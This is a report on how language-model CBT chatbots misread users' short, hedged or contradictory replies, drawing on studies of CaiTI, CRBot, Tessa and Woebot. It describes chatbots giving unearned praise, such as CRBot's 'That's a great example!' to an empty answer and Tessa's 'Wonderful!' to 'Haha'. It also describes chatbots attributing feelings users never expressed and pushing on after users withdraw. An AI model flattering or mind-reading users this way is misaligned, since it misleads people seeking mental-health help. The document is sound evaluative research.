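# How language-model chatbots for cognitive behavioural therapy misread their users

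## How a CBT chatbot runs a session and where it can misread the user

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a structured talking therapy that works on the links between thoughts, feelings and behaviour. Therapists use it mostly for anxiety and depression. *Cognitive behavioural therapy*, a patient guide from the South London and Maudsley mental health trust, describes how negative thoughts and feelings trap a person in a vicious cycle. CBT tries to break that cycle by dividing large problems into smaller parts, and it deals with present problems more than with the past.

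CBT has a set order of steps and a stock of standard questions, so it is easier to turn into software than most talking therapies. Early CBT chatbots followed scripts. Many newer ones use large language models, programs that compose each reply from the text of the conversation. Such a chatbot has to interpret the user's last message before it can take the next step, and sometimes it gets this wrong. It may treat a doubtful "maybe" as a yes, attribute a feeling the user never mentioned, or state a conclusion when it should have asked a question.

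### One thought, worked through

Most of these chatbots teach cognitive restructuring, which means finding an unhelpful thought, testing it against evidence and forming a more balanced one. People who do this on paper fill in a form. The *Thought record* from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) has seven prompts: the situation, the first feelings, the unhelpful thoughts, the evidence for them, the evidence against them, a more realistic alternative, and the feelings afterwards. A chatbot turns the form into a conversation, as in the following invented example.

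A user, Leila, tells the chatbot that her manager walked past her desk that morning without saying hello. The chatbot asks how that felt, and Leila writes "fine. well, a bit sick actually". It asks what went through her mind, and she answers "she hated my report". When it asks why she thinks so, Leila explains that the manager normally says hello and has not mentioned the report since Monday. The chatbot asks for evidence against this, and she writes "dunno". It then asks more specifically what the manager was doing at the time, and Leila remembers that the manager was on the phone. She adds that the manager disliked another report in the spring and told her so the same day. The chatbot asks whether these facts allow a different explanation, and Leila writes "maybe she was just busy". When it asks how much she believes that, she answers "half". Finally, she concludes in her own words that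 she does not know yet what her manager thinks of the report, but that the manager was on the phone and usually speaks up when something is wrong. She feels less sick, though still a little worried.

"She hated my report" is an automatic thought, one that comes to mind at once in a situation and shapes how the person feels. Leila's closing words are the balanced thought. They don't promise that the manager liked the report, because Leila has no evidence of that. Not every session produces a balanced thought. The NHS's *Reframing unhelpful thoughts* tells readers that they will not always be able to change a thought but can still benefit from the exercise.

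Judith Beck, president of a CBT training centre in Pennsylvania, explains in the Beck Institute's *Why CBT Therapists Don't Challenge Clients' Cognitions and Why It Matters* (2024) that therapists often cannot know in advance how distorted a thought is. A client who thinks "My partner is cheating on me" may be right. Therapist and client therefore test the thought together, which is called collaborative empiricism. Their main tool is Socratic questioning, in which the therapist asks open questions that help the client examine a thought and reach their own conclusion. Beck describes a client, Brenda, who heard from nobody over a weekend and concluded that no one cared about her. Beck knew that Brenda had a daughter who visited most Sundays, but instead of telling Brenda she was wrong, she asked whether there could be another reason the daughter had not called. Brenda remembered a big project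 due that week. When Brenda was still "not sure", Beck asked about further evidence and left the conclusion to her.

The chatbot links its questions with two kinds of reply, reflection and validation. A reflection restates what the user said or felt, with little or nothing added. *LLM-based Conversational AI Therapist for Daily Functioning Screening and Psychotherapeutic Intervention* (Nie, Shao and colleagues, 2024), which describes a chatbot called CaiTI, distinguishes three types. A simple reflection repeats the user's words in slightly different form, an affective reflection gives back the emotion, and a reframing reflection puts a new interpretation on what the user said. The risk of error rises with the amount added, so it is highest for reframing reflections. Validation tells the user that their feeling is understandable. "It's unsettling not to hear back" validates Leila's unease,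 whereas "It's awful when a manager hates your work" endorses the thought she is supposed to be testing.

### Mind-reading, by the user and by the chatbot

A cognitive distortion is a recurring error in thinking that CBT teaches people to notice, such as catastrophising, which means expecting the worst. Leila's thought is mind-reading, which means treating a guess about what someone thinks or feels as fact. *Unhelpful thinking styles*, a patient booklet from the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital, suggests that people check such a thought by asking whether they are only guessing, what evidence supports the guess, and whether the thoughts they attribute to the other person might really be their own.

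The same questions apply to the chatbot. Suppose it had answered "a bit sick" with "You're terrified of losing your job." Leila has mentioned neither terror nor dismissal, so the chatbot would have no evidence for this reply and would be mind-reading, the habit it is meant to help her notice. The question about whose thoughts these are also roughly applies. A language model builds its replies from patterns in its training text, where trouble with a manager probably often goes with fear of losing the job, so the fear could have come from that text rather than from Leila.

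Human therapists can fall into the same habit. Young and Beck's *Cognitive Therapy Scale Rating Manual* (1980), a guide for grading therapy sessions, calls it "clairvoyance" when a therapist suggests an automatic thought that the patient has not mentioned. In its example, a patient wants to run away on entering a bowling alley and cannot say why. The therapist suggests that the patient didn't want to bowl alone, and the patient replies, "Maybe. I'm not sure." The therapist then guesses that the patient was thinking bowling would not solve their problems, and agrees with this on the patient's behalf. In the contrasting version, the therapist asks the patient to close their eyes and picture walking in. The patient then identifies a thought far from either guess, that everyone will laugh at how badly they bowl.

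Young and Beck object to clairvoyance, in which the therapist guesses the patient's thoughts. They argue that it makes the patient less of a collaborator, gives the patient no practice in catching such thoughts alone at home, and takes the session in an unproductive direction when the guess is wrong. Their one exception is that when other methods have failed, the therapist may suggest several plausible thoughts and let the patient choose.

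A chatbot should sometimes infer more than the user says. Young and Beck also give a low grade for understanding to therapists who reflect what a patient explicitly says but miss hints that something else is going on. They recommend that the therapist sum up what the patient seems to be saying and ask the patient to modify or "fine tune" the summary, so that the patient can correct a wrong inference. Judith Beck gives Brenda the same chance when she asks, "I wonder, did you feel lonely this weekend?" Brenda had not mentioned loneliness, but the question leaves her free to say no. Over-interpretation, as the term is used below, is the error of adding a feeling, thought, cause or connection that the user's words do not support. Asking tentatively about such a feeling is a much milder form of this error than stating that the user has it.

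### Scripted, free-running and hybrid chatbots

How a chatbot can misread Leila depends partly on how it produces its replies. In *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort these chatbots into three types. Rule-based chatbots follow predefined scripts or decision rules. Generative chatbots use a language model or similar engine to write their replies. Hybrids combine scripted therapy modules with generative or other language-processing parts.

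A scripted chatbot needs to understand very little. In *Using a conversational agent for thought recording as a cognitive therapy task*, Burger, Neerincx and Brinkman (2022) tested one called Luca with 308 people. Users pressed buttons for almost everything. They typed freely only in the fields of the thought record (situation, emotion, automatic thought, behaviour) and in a follow-up exercise that asked the same question about each successive answer. A script like this cannot tell a user that she is terrified unless somebody wrote that line beforehand, but its next line may ignore what she typed. Burger and colleagues report that users of Woebot, a well-known early therapy chatbot, most often named its lack of understanding as the greatest nuisance.

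A free-running language model receives the developer's instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and the user's new message as text, and returns text. Many people use such models for therapy with no clinician involved. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) describes thousands of users who adapt public chatbots to their own mental health needs. Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, cite a report that one Character.ai character, "Licensed CBT Therapist", had hosted nearly 20 million chats.

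Young and Beck expect a therapist to notice tone of voice and other non-verbal signs, since a patient may sound angry without recognising the anger. A text chatbot misses these signs. When a user types "maybe she was just busy", it cannot detect the shrug or the relief that would help a therapist judge how the user meant it. Letting users speak does not necessarily help. CaiTI accepts speech, but for privacy reasons it analyses only the words.

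Hybrid chatbots are meant to combine the order of a script with the fluency of a language model. In an online experiment with 43 people, Sun, de Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Script-Strategy Aligned Generation*, found that language models that followed expert-written dialogue scored higher on empathy, relevance and adherence to therapeutic principles than either a rule-based chatbot or an unguided model. A ten-day field study with 21 people tested a looser version, in which experts supplied the topics and key questions and the model chose a strategy, such as asking or reflecting, before it wrote each reply. This version did about as well with less than 40% of the expert-written content. However, the scripts were about physical activity, and scores for empathy or relevance don't measure how often a chatbot misreads a reply.

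*Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* describes a scripted chatbot rebuilt on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. In early tests, the more freely the chatbot conversed, the less it kept to the treatment protocol, so its developers went back to a fixed sequence of seven phases.

The distinction also limits what clinical trials can show. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, pooled ten randomised trials and found a benefit for depressive symptoms but no significant one for anxiety. Eight of the ten chatbots drew on established responses, and only two generated their own. The pooled result is therefore weak evidence about chatbots that write their own replies, which are the most able to attribute an invented feeling to the user.

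### The decisions at each turn

Each time Leila sends a message, the chatbot has to decide whether her answer is usable, what it means, what it may reflect back to her, and whether to ask a question, guide her or move on. Some systems, such as CaiTI, assign these decisions to separate components. In others, a single model makes them all implicitly as it writes a reply. The table marks these decisions in Leila's conversation.

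| Leila's words | What they support | A reasonable next step | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fine. well, a bit sick actually" | She corrects "fine" to "a bit sick" | Reflect "a bit sick" and ask what went through her mind | Hearing only "fine" and dropping the subject, or naming a feeling she did not name |
| "she hated my report" | A thought about the manager, not yet a fact | Ask what makes her think so | Reflecting the thought as fact, or explaining what the manager "really" felt |
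| "dunno" | She has no answer to this question | Ask something narrower | Recording that no contrary evidence exists, or supplying the evidence for her |
| "maybe she was just busy" | She considers this possible | Ask how far she believes it | Treating the matter as settled |
| "half" | A complete answer to the question | Ask for a balanced thought in her own words | Rejecting it as too short, or announcing that the first thought was false |

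The length of an answer is a poor guide to whether the chatbot can use it. The single word "half" fully answers the question, while a long paragraph about the manager's character may contain no evidence about the report. If the chatbot accepts an empty answer, it has nothing to use in the next step, but if it rejects a good one, the user feels marked down in an exercise that isn't meant to be graded.

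Hedged replies are the hardest to interpret, because a tentative "maybe" or "I guess" may signal doubt or disagreement. In *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a mental health professional who read transcripts noticed the chatbot taking "maybe" as a yes. Contradictory replies are also hard to interpret. "Fine" and "a bit sick" cannot both describe how Leila felt, and the word "actually" shows which one she stands by, but users do not always give such a clue.

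A chatbot can choose the wrong next step by misjudging the pace or by giving too much guidance. Young and Beck describe therapists who change topic before the patient has absorbed a new perspective, and others who labour a point the patient has already grasped. Overstepping guidance means giving advice, leading questions or ready-made conclusions when the chatbot should have asked what the user thinks. After Leila's "dunno", for instance, the chatbot could write that the manager was obviously busy and that Leila should email her. Saying the manager was busy is mind-reading again, this time about someone who is not in the conversation.

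These errors carry over into later turns because the model's input includes its own earlier replies. In CaiTI's CBT exercise, each stage receives everything the user and chatbot wrote in earlier stages. If the chatbot has written that Leila is terrified of losing her job, its input for the next question includes that sentence. Her failure to object would not confirm that the sentence is true. Young and Beck observe that depressed patients often indicate understanding out of compliance, so they want the therapist to ask for corrections instead of waiting for them.

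### Ordinary misreadings and suicidal crises

All the errors in the table are ordinary misunderstandings that occur while a user works through an everyday problem. Missing a sign of suicidal intent is a different kind of failure, and developers and evaluators treat it separately. Wang and colleagues' chatbot ran a dedicated check for extreme distress or self-harm at every step of the exercise, and showed crisis resources when it found either. Golden and Aboujaoude cite a test of five general-purpose models in which harmful replies to people in crisis were rare but did occur. The researchers who ran the test argued that in a crisis the rare worst cases matter more than average performance. The average rate is informative for errors such as a misread "maybe", because a single instance usually does limited harm and the user can correct it in the next message if the chatbot leaves room for that.

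## One system whose errors were counted: CaiTI

CaiTI divides the decisions made at each turn among separate components, so its developers could count each component's errors. Nie and colleagues built it at Columbia University with four licensed psychotherapists, using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and reported their results in March 2024. Newer models have replaced both, so the error rates below describe chatbots of that period. The study is still useful because the therapists checked thousands of replies to real users and the researchers sorted the faulty ones by cause.

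CaiTI grew out of earlier work on monitoring people at home. The group's project page, *Towards AI-based Mental Health Providers*, describes a 2022 "AI therapist" that used smart devices and robot vacuum cleaners, as well as conversation, to infer how an occupant was coping. CaiTI relies mainly on conversation and runs on a phone, a computer or an Amazon smart speaker.

### From the user's answer to the chatbot's reply

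Each session starts with a check-in on 37 areas of daily life, such as sleep, work, alcohol and family. The therapists wrote 7 to 11 sample questions for each area. A component called the Questioner chooses the next area, favouring those where the user has had trouble before, and GPT-4 rewords the question so that it doesn't sound the same every day. A second component, the Response Analyzer, splits the user's answer into sentences and labels each sentence with an area and a score: 0 if the user is doing well, 1 for a problem that needs no immediate action, and 2 for one that needs attention.

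Suppose Leila, asked about her colleagues, writes "my manager ignored me this morning", and the Response Analyzer scores this as 2. CaiTI rephrases her words slightly and asks for more detail. Her next answer goes to the Reasoner, which checks whether it is valid. In this part of the session, an answer is valid if it relates to the question or to what she said before. If Leila changes the subject, the Guide steers her back to the manager. Once she gives a valid answer, the Validator writes an empathic reply that combines an affective reflection with an affirmation, a statement of the user's strengths. Both techniques come from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that builds on a person's own reasons to change.

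The session ends with the CBT exercise. The user picks one area to work on, and CaiTI uses the earlier conversation to describe the situation. The user then recognises an unhelpful thought in stage 1, challenges it in stage 2 and reframes it in stage 3. Each stage has its own Questioner, Reasoner and Guide.

The standard for a valid answer changes with the stage. "She hated my report" is mind-reading, but it should pass stage 1, where the therapists wanted the Reasoner to accept distorted thoughts because the exercise needs one to work on. In stage 2, the Reasoner would probably reject "dunno", and the Guide would then explain what was missing and suggest how to improve the answer. The therapists also wanted the Guide to point out any cognitive distortion in an invalid answer. That is a reasonable request for a CBT assistant, but naming a distortion requires interpreting what the user meant,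 so the instruction leaves room for over-interpretation.

If the user keeps giving invalid answers, CaiTI ends the exercise and recommends professional help. One passage in Nie and colleagues' paper sets the limit at two attempts, and another sets it at three. Their counts show up to three attempts, a first answer and as many as two more after guidance.

The researchers split the work this way to stop one model's flaws from spreading through the whole session. They gave each Reasoner, Guide and Validator a prompt with its task, a required format and three or four worked examples. A Reasoner returns only a 0 or a 1, but Guides and Validators write free text, which is where a chatbot can attribute a feeling to the user.

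### Bench tests on prepared answers

Before anyone used CaiTI at home, the researchers compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two smaller Llama 2 models from Meta on sets of answers that the therapists had prepared. One set contained 593 answers to follow-up questions, 244 of them invalid. Both GPT models identified all 244 invalid answers. GPT-4 wrongly rejected about 13 of the 349 valid answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo about 16. The Llama models also tended to reject valid answers, and their overall accuracy was 69% to 75%.

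The therapists wrote 146 situations for the CBT exercise, each with an answer for all three stages. Only 15 answers were invalid in stage 1, 17 in stage 2 and 33 in stage 3. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of these Reasoners, because a program that accepted every answer would have been right about 90% of the time in stage 1. GPT-3.5 Turbo was 95% accurate in stage 1 but accepted 5 of the 15 invalid answers, and in stage 2 it accepted 7 of the 17. GPT-4 accepted one invalid answer in stage 1 and none in stage 2, but it rejected about five valid answers in stage 1, compared with two for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

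The therapists then read what the models wrote. The table gives the number of replies they found unsatisfactory, worked out from the published percentages.

| Task | Replies read per model | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-13b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide after an invalid follow-up answer | 244 | 13 | 12 | 76 |
| Validator's empathic reply | 593 | 19 | 24 | 98 |
| CBT Guide, stage 1 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
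| CBT Guide, stage 2 | 17 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CBT Guide, stage 3 | 33 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the CBT exercise, GPT-4 gave weaker guidance than the older and smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. Of GPT-4's 65 replies, 5 were unsatisfactory, compared with 1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The therapists said GPT-4 sometimes seemed to be "reading into the user's feelings" instead of guiding the user objectively. They saw very little of this from the Llama models in stages 2 and 3. Instead, the Llama follow-up Guides lost track of the topic when the user did, and one Llama Validator tried to solve the user's problem when its task was to acknowledge the feeling.

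Nie and colleagues find the difference unsurprising because the GPT models are larger and learned from more text. That may explain why GPT-4 added more than Llama did in stage 3, but not why GPT-3.5 Turbo, which by the researchers' figures is many times larger than either Llama model, gave the best CBT guidance of all. A gap of four replies out of 65 could also be chance, so the scores are weak evidence that GPT-4 made more errors of this kind than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The therapists' comment is better evidence that GPT-4 made such errors.

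The researchers used these results, along with response time and computing needs, to choose the models for the version that users received. They considered GPT-4 better at judging answers and GPT-3.5 Turbo more suitable for guidance and empathic replies. The faulty replies in the field study therefore probably came mostly from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had seemed less likely to read things into an answer.

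### Twenty users at home

Ten men and ten women aged 18 to 40 took part. All were students or employed, and none reported a history of serious mental or physical illness. They used CaiTI for 14 days, with laboratory sessions on the first and last day and sessions at home in between, ideally once a day and at least twice a week. The researchers told them that the conversation would include elements of psychotherapy but did not explain how CBT works, to avoid influencing their answers. Four participants continued for another 24 weeks while also seeing a licensed therapist regularly.

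The two periods together produced 454 sessions. The four therapists who had helped to design CaiTI labelled its output individually, and the majority decided. This procedure probably lowered the error count, because a fault that only one therapist noticed did not count. Nie and colleagues do not report how often the four disagreed or what happened when they split two against two. The raters were also well disposed towards the system. One told the researchers, "I would love to see some of my clients use this."

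The Response Analyzer made few errors. It assigned 97.6% of the users' sentences to the right area of life, and its scores for how well the user was doing were 99.4% accurate. The Reasoner that checked follow-up answers accepted only one invalid answer but rejected 42 valid ones. Nie and colleagues call this acceptable because the Guide would then help the user to give a better answer. But a user whose valid answer is rejected has to answer again, and may conclude that the first answer was wrong.

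### 69 faulty empathic replies

The Validator wrote 2,013 empathic replies, and the therapists judged 69 of them, or 3.4%, slightly inappropriate. The researchers gave one cause for each:

| Cause | Faulty replies |
|---|---|
| The user's follow-up answer had fewer than three words | 24 |
| The user's first and follow-up answers were inconsistent | 15 |
| The model added its own interpretation | 30 |

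More than half of the faulty replies came after answers that would be hard for anyone to interpret. If Leila had answered the follow-up question with just "bad", the Validator would have had to write an empathic reply about a feeling she had barely described. Nie and colleagues blame the model for the other 30 faulty replies, in which it added interpretation to answers that were neither very short nor inconsistent. These categories are less distinct than they look in the table, because a model with only one word to work with has to invent or stay vague. Some of the 24 replies to short answers may therefore have contained added interpretation too.

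The table also does not show how often CaiTI mishandled short answers, because the researchers do not report how many of the 2,013 answers had fewer than three words. If 100 did, CaiTI mishandled about a quarter of them. If 1,000 did, it mishandled about one in forty, which would be lower than its overall error rate. The researchers do not report the total number of inconsistent answers either. The figures show only that these two kinds of answer accounted for 39 of the 69 faults.

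Users did not seem to mind the errors much. They rated CaiTI's ability to understand them and chat naturally at 4.35 out of 5 on the first day and 4.5 on the last. Several praised how it validated their feelings. One user complained that the consolation was "not pointed enough" and would have suited anyone with the same problem, which is the opposite of over-interpretation. A Validator that adds nothing to what the user said avoids mind-reading, but its replies can become so general that they no longer seem to be about the user.

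Ratings like these are a weak check on accuracy. A user may accept a warm reply that is slightly wrong, and the people in this study had no transcripts in which to mark errors. The symptom scores are no better a check, because all four long-term users were in therapy at the time and the study had no comparison group. Three of the four became less anxious and depressed on standard questionnaires, and one fluctuated between mild and minimal symptoms.

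### Mind-reading in the CBT exercise

All 454 sessions ended with a CBT exercise, and most users needed little help with it. In stage 1, for example, the Reasoner rejected 23 of the 454 first answers, which led to guidance. CaiTI ended 12 exercises early because the user ran out of attempts: three in stage 1, six in stage 2 and three in stage 3.

The Guides stepped in 103 times, and the therapists found eight of these replies less than ideal. The most common fault was that the Guide tried to read the user's mind and assumed too much about how the user's earlier answers were related. Leila, for instance, says that her manager normally greets her and, separately, that the manager has not mentioned the report since Monday. A Guide making this error might tell her that she took the missed greeting as a punishment for the report, though she did not mention punishment or connect the two facts.

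CaiTI's design makes this error easy to make, because the Guide receives all the earlier answers and must write something helpful when the latest one has failed. The follow-up Guides in the check-in had the same weakness. The therapists found five of these Guides' 107 replies imperfect, because the Guide had overinterpreted the relationship between two answers or missed part of what the user said.

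Nie and colleagues add that none of the eight CBT replies completely misguided the user or led them in the wrong direction. This is reassuring about serious harm, but it is a low standard. A Guide that supplies Leila with a motive for her thought has not sent her in the wrong direction, yet she may spend stage 2 challenging a thought she never had. The researchers do not report whether any users objected to such a reply or went along with it.

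GPT-3.5 Turbo also appears to have done worse in the field than in the bench test. If it wrote the guidance, as the researchers' choice of models implies, its share of weak CBT replies rose from 1 in 65 to 8 in 103. The numbers are small, but they don't fit the researchers' general observation that the components did at least as well with real users as on the prepared answers.

These counts do not cover all of CaiTI's output. The researchers did not benchmark the component that repeats the user's words before a follow-up question, because they regarded the task as basic. They also gave no error count for the description of the situation that opens each CBT exercise. CaiTI writes that description itself, so a misreading there would affect all three stages.

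### Figures that do not agree

Several of the published figures conflict with one another.

| Subject | Reported figure | What other figures imply |
|---|---|---|
| Weak CBT guidance in stage 2 | Three replies | Two, from an accuracy of 95.45% on 44 replies |
| Follow-up answers that the Reasoner rejected | 107, each leading to guidance | About 140, from 42 wrong rejections and a precision of 70% |
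| Accuracy of the follow-up Guide | 96.57% in the text, 95.32% in the results table | 95.3%, from five imperfect replies out of 107 |
| Exercises that reached stage 3 | 448 | 445, from 451 that entered stage 2 and six that ended there |
| Use by the four long-term users | Two to three sessions a day for 24 weeks | At least 1,344 sessions, against 454 for all users together |

The conflict over stage 2 changes the total of weak CBT replies only from eight to seven out of 103. The 96.57% accuracy given for the follow-up Guide is identical to the Validator's, so it is probably a copying error.

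The number of rejected follow-up answers matters more. Precision is the share of rejections that were correct, so at 70% precision the 42 wrong rejections would be 30% of about 140. If the Reasoner rejected only 107 answers, the 42 would be 39% of them. Either way, when CaiTI asked a user to try again, there was roughly a one-in-three chance that the user had already given a valid answer. On the therapists' test set, only about 5% of GPT-4's rejections were wrong. The share rose mainly because invalid answers were common in that set and rare among real users. The Reasoner wrongly rejected a smaller share of valid answers at home than in the test, but it had so few invalid answers to reject that wrong rejections made up a larger share of all its rejections.

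How often participants used CaiTI affects whose conversations the error counts reflect. "Daily" may be a slip for "weekly". Two to three sessions a week would give the four long-term users between 192 and 288 sessions and leave 8 to 13 for each of the twenty participants during the first 14 days, which fits the instructions they received. The four long-term users, all of them in therapy, would then have supplied roughly 54% to 71% of all sessions, including their own from the first 14 days. If one of them habitually wrote one-word answers, that alone could account for many of the 24 faulty replies to short answers.

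### Later work with CaiTI's exercises

The preprint record for Nie and colleagues' paper lists one version, dated 16 March 2024, and no journal publication. It lists no corrections of the discrepancies.

Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) reused the therapists' material in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, giving the 146 CBT situations to four newer models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Three other language models graded the replies on six yes-or-no criteria, including clinical accuracy, completeness and whether the reply suited the particular client. Average scores ranged from 0.93 to 0.96 out of 1. The lowest scores, between 0.75 and 0.79, were for preserving the intention of the therapist's answer.

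These scores do not show that newer models have stopped mind-reading, because none of the six criteria measures whether a reply adds a feeling or motive that the client never expressed. The task also differed, since Suhas and colleagues had each model write the challenge and the balanced thought itself, whereas CaiTI asked the user for both and offered guidance only when an answer failed. The researchers also point out that their exercises follow no treatment manual, which makes it harder to tell a model's error from a legitimate difference in approach.

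To reduce CaiTI's errors, Nie and colleagues planned to add a component that would reason step by step about each reply from a Guide or Validator and check it for "reading user's minds" and excessive assumptions. They also considered splitting the existing tasks into smaller ones. Both changes would make users wait longer for each reply, and the group intended to study that trade-off and to test CaiTI with patients who have mental disorders. They do not appear to have published results from any of this work.

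## Reading short, hedged and contradictory replies

More than half of CaiTI's faulty empathic replies followed answers that were very short or inconsistent with an earlier one. Short answers are hard to interpret because the same word can mean several things. "Fine" can mean that a user feels well, would rather not say, or wants the next question. "Maybe" can mean that they are considering an idea or politely turning it down, and "done" can mean that they have finished an exercise or have had enough of it.

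A chatbot has to reply even when the user's message is unclear, and a language model does so by producing a plausible continuation of the conversation. Developers also train these models on replies that people rate as helpful, and continuing the exercise probably looks more helpful than admitting confusion. The model therefore tends to settle on one interpretation and reply without telling the user that others were possible.

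### Four situations behind an unclear reply

Sometimes the user has said too little. If the chatbot asks Leila how the missed greeting felt and she writes "bad", her reply shows only that the feeling was unpleasant. She isn't necessarily avoiding the question, and a narrower one may be enough to get a fuller answer.

A hedged reply such as "maybe" or "I guess" does answer the question, but it leaves open how far the user agrees. In the first example, when Leila said "maybe she was just busy", the chatbot asked how much she believed it, and she gave a clear answer, "half".

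Withdrawal is visible only over several turns. Suppose Leila begins by writing two or three sentences at a time, then replies "yeah", "idk" and "sure". Each could pass as an answer, but together they suggest that she is tired, bored, upset or annoyed with the chatbot. A better question about the report won't help if she no longer wants to talk about it. The chatbot has to compare these replies with her earlier messages, because someone who has written single words from the start has not withdrawn.

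In the last situation, the user contradicts herself. Leila says that her manager normally greets her, and ten minutes later she writes "she always ignores me". She may be exaggerating because she is upset, or thinking of other occasions. The chatbot can't tell which, so it should mention both statements and ask how they fit together. But some contradictions are a sign of progress. Cognitive restructuring is meant to help people move from "She hated my report" to "I don't know yet what she thinks of it". Holding Leila to her first answer would undo that progress, but always accepting her latest answer would lose the useful fact that her manager normally greets her.

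### CRBot's transcripts

Clinicians who read transcripts of real conversations with the chatbot CRBot have described how it handled hedged replies and withdrawal. Wang and colleagues built CRBot on GPT-4 to guide people through cognitive restructuring. Five practising counsellors helped the researchers write its instructions and ten examples of how to respond. The examples covered situations such as a user having no negative thought to work on, or getting stuck when challenging a thought. The researchers do not list a user losing interest among the situations they name.

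The researchers invited about 150 people from their earlier projects and excluded anyone with severe symptoms of depression or anxiety. Nineteen people aged 18 to 23 took part, and their symptoms were mild on average. They used CRBot on their own and produced 95 dialogues.

| | Users | CRBot |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 718 | 810 |
| Words | 8,924 | 23,542 |
| Average words per message | 12 | 29 |
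| Fewest and most words in one dialogue | 16 and 373 | 104 and 520 |

Users' messages averaged twelve words, which is often enough to interpret, but their length varied widely. In the shortest dialogue, the user wrote 16 words in total over at least three messages.

Four other mental health professionals then reviewed the transcripts. Each read 24 randomly chosen dialogues and commented aloud, over about three hour-long video calls. That makes 96 readings of 95 dialogues, and some dialogues went to more than one reviewer, so a few probably went unread. The researchers asked the reviewers to consider whether CRBot followed accepted therapeutic practice, how well it guided users, and whether anything raised ethical or safety concerns. When reviewers disagreed significantly about a dialogue, they reread it and tried to agree.

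All four thought that CRBot followed the main phases of cognitive restructuring, and they praised its Socratic questions. But one reviewer noticed that CRBot seemed to take "maybe" as a yes, although in the reviewer's experience it is often "a little bit closer to a 'no'". CRBot would respond with encouragement or start a new line of questions. When clients answer "sure, maybe" to a healthier thought, another reviewer takes it as a sign that the suggestion came too early and stops to explore the uncertainty.

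CRBot also gave users praise they had not earned. In one dialogue, it was helping a user challenge a distorted thought and replied, "That's a great example!" when the user had barely offered one. According to Wang and colleagues, it seemed to rely on such phrases most when users were least engaged. This kind of praise sounds false, and it also marks the step as complete, so the chatbot never asks for the missing example and the user has to form a balanced thought with little evidence.

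CRBot also had trouble with users who withdrew. One user sent a run of short, disinterested replies, but CRBot kept pushing the next steps of the exercise. A reviewer explained that a therapist considers "the accumulation of responses" and may conclude that the client doesn't want to engage. The therapist might then ask about other sources of stress, try a different exercise or acknowledge the reluctance openly. Wang and colleagues also describe a case they did not observe, in which a user who has been writing moderately long messages suddenly sends a very short one. Therapists may recognise this as a withdrawal rupture, meaning that the client has partly disengaged from them, but the researchers doubt that a language model would notice.

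The reviewers described these errors without counting them, so the study cannot show how often CRBot misread a "maybe". The researchers also did not report asking users what they had meant. Like CRBot, the reviewers had only the text, so their reading of "maybe" as closer to "no" is an informed guess. Programming a chatbot to treat every "maybe" as a refusal would be a mistake. The stronger criticism is that CRBot continued without checking what the user meant.

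### "Done", "Haha" and other replies to scripted chatbots

Chatbots misread short replies even before they used language models. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes Tessa, a scripted chatbot that delivered a CBT-based programme to women at risk of an eating disorder. The team reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users to find Tessa's faulty replies.

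Several of Tessa's exercises began with "think about" or "write down", and some users answered "done" or "okay". The researchers could not tell whether these users had lost interest or had done the exercise without typing their answers. One user wrote, "I wrote some stuff down", so at least one had taken the instruction literally. The wording had not made clear that users should type their answers in the chat, so the team changed it to "please share with me".

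Tessa also praised users when their replies didn't call for it. When it asked users to commit to a month without negative talk about bodies, one replied "Haha", and Tessa answered "Wonderful!" Another, asked what made her feel good about herself, wrote "I can't think of anything", and Tessa told her to keep recognising her great qualities. It classified "No, sorry" as a yes. The scriptwriters had written most of these responses for the answers they expected, and Tessa sent them even when a user's reply didn't fit.

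Tessa, a scripted chatbot, sometimes handled short answers better than long ones. It asked users whether they could think of happy, attractive people who were not thin, and answered a no with "This is a common misinterpretation." That reply generally worked when the user had written only "no", but it seemed to dismiss everything she had said when she added an explanation. A script works well for short replies that its writers foresaw, while a language model can respond to the explanation but may infer too much from a bare "no".

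Chan and colleagues replaced most of the praise with neutral lines and wrote separate responses for negative or uncertain answers. Of the 52,129 comments, 26,305 came after many of these changes, and the team found only a few minor errors in these later comments. However, the people who designed the changes also judged the results, and they did not measure how much reviewers agreed or whether users had a better experience. CRBot's "great example" suggests that a more capable model does not remove the problem by itself, since GPT-4 could have written any reply but still praised an answer with almost no content.

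Users of Woebot had complained of similar failures in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017), which assigned 34 young adults to the chatbot for two weeks. Woebot followed a decision tree and accepted both suggested and typed replies. Asked about the worst part of using it, ten people said that it failed to understand some answers or could not handle unexpected ones. Four described conversations that went in loops, and two found it repetitive. Despite these failures, overall satisfaction was high, at 4.3 out of 5.

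When Woebot misunderstood a user, the error was easy to notice because its next line didn't fit. A language model can respond smoothly to an answer it has misread, which makes the error harder to spot. Some users adapt to the model. In *LLM-powered socially assistive robot-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy exercises*, Kian, Zong and colleagues (2026) gave university students daily CBT exercises through a robot, a chatbot or a worksheet. The twelve students in the chatbot group used GPT-3.5, an old model by the time the study appeared. In interviews, participants said they had learned that giving more detail brought richer and more relevant replies. Some also had to work to keep the conversation going.

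The researchers do not say how many students learned to do this. The habit is useful for people who can put their troubles into words, but it leaves users to work around the chatbot's weakness. Someone who writes "idk" because they are exhausted or ashamed is less likely to discover that a longer message would help. The study also excluded people with moderately severe or severe depression, who may find it especially hard to write at length.

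### Early assumptions in experiments on conversation

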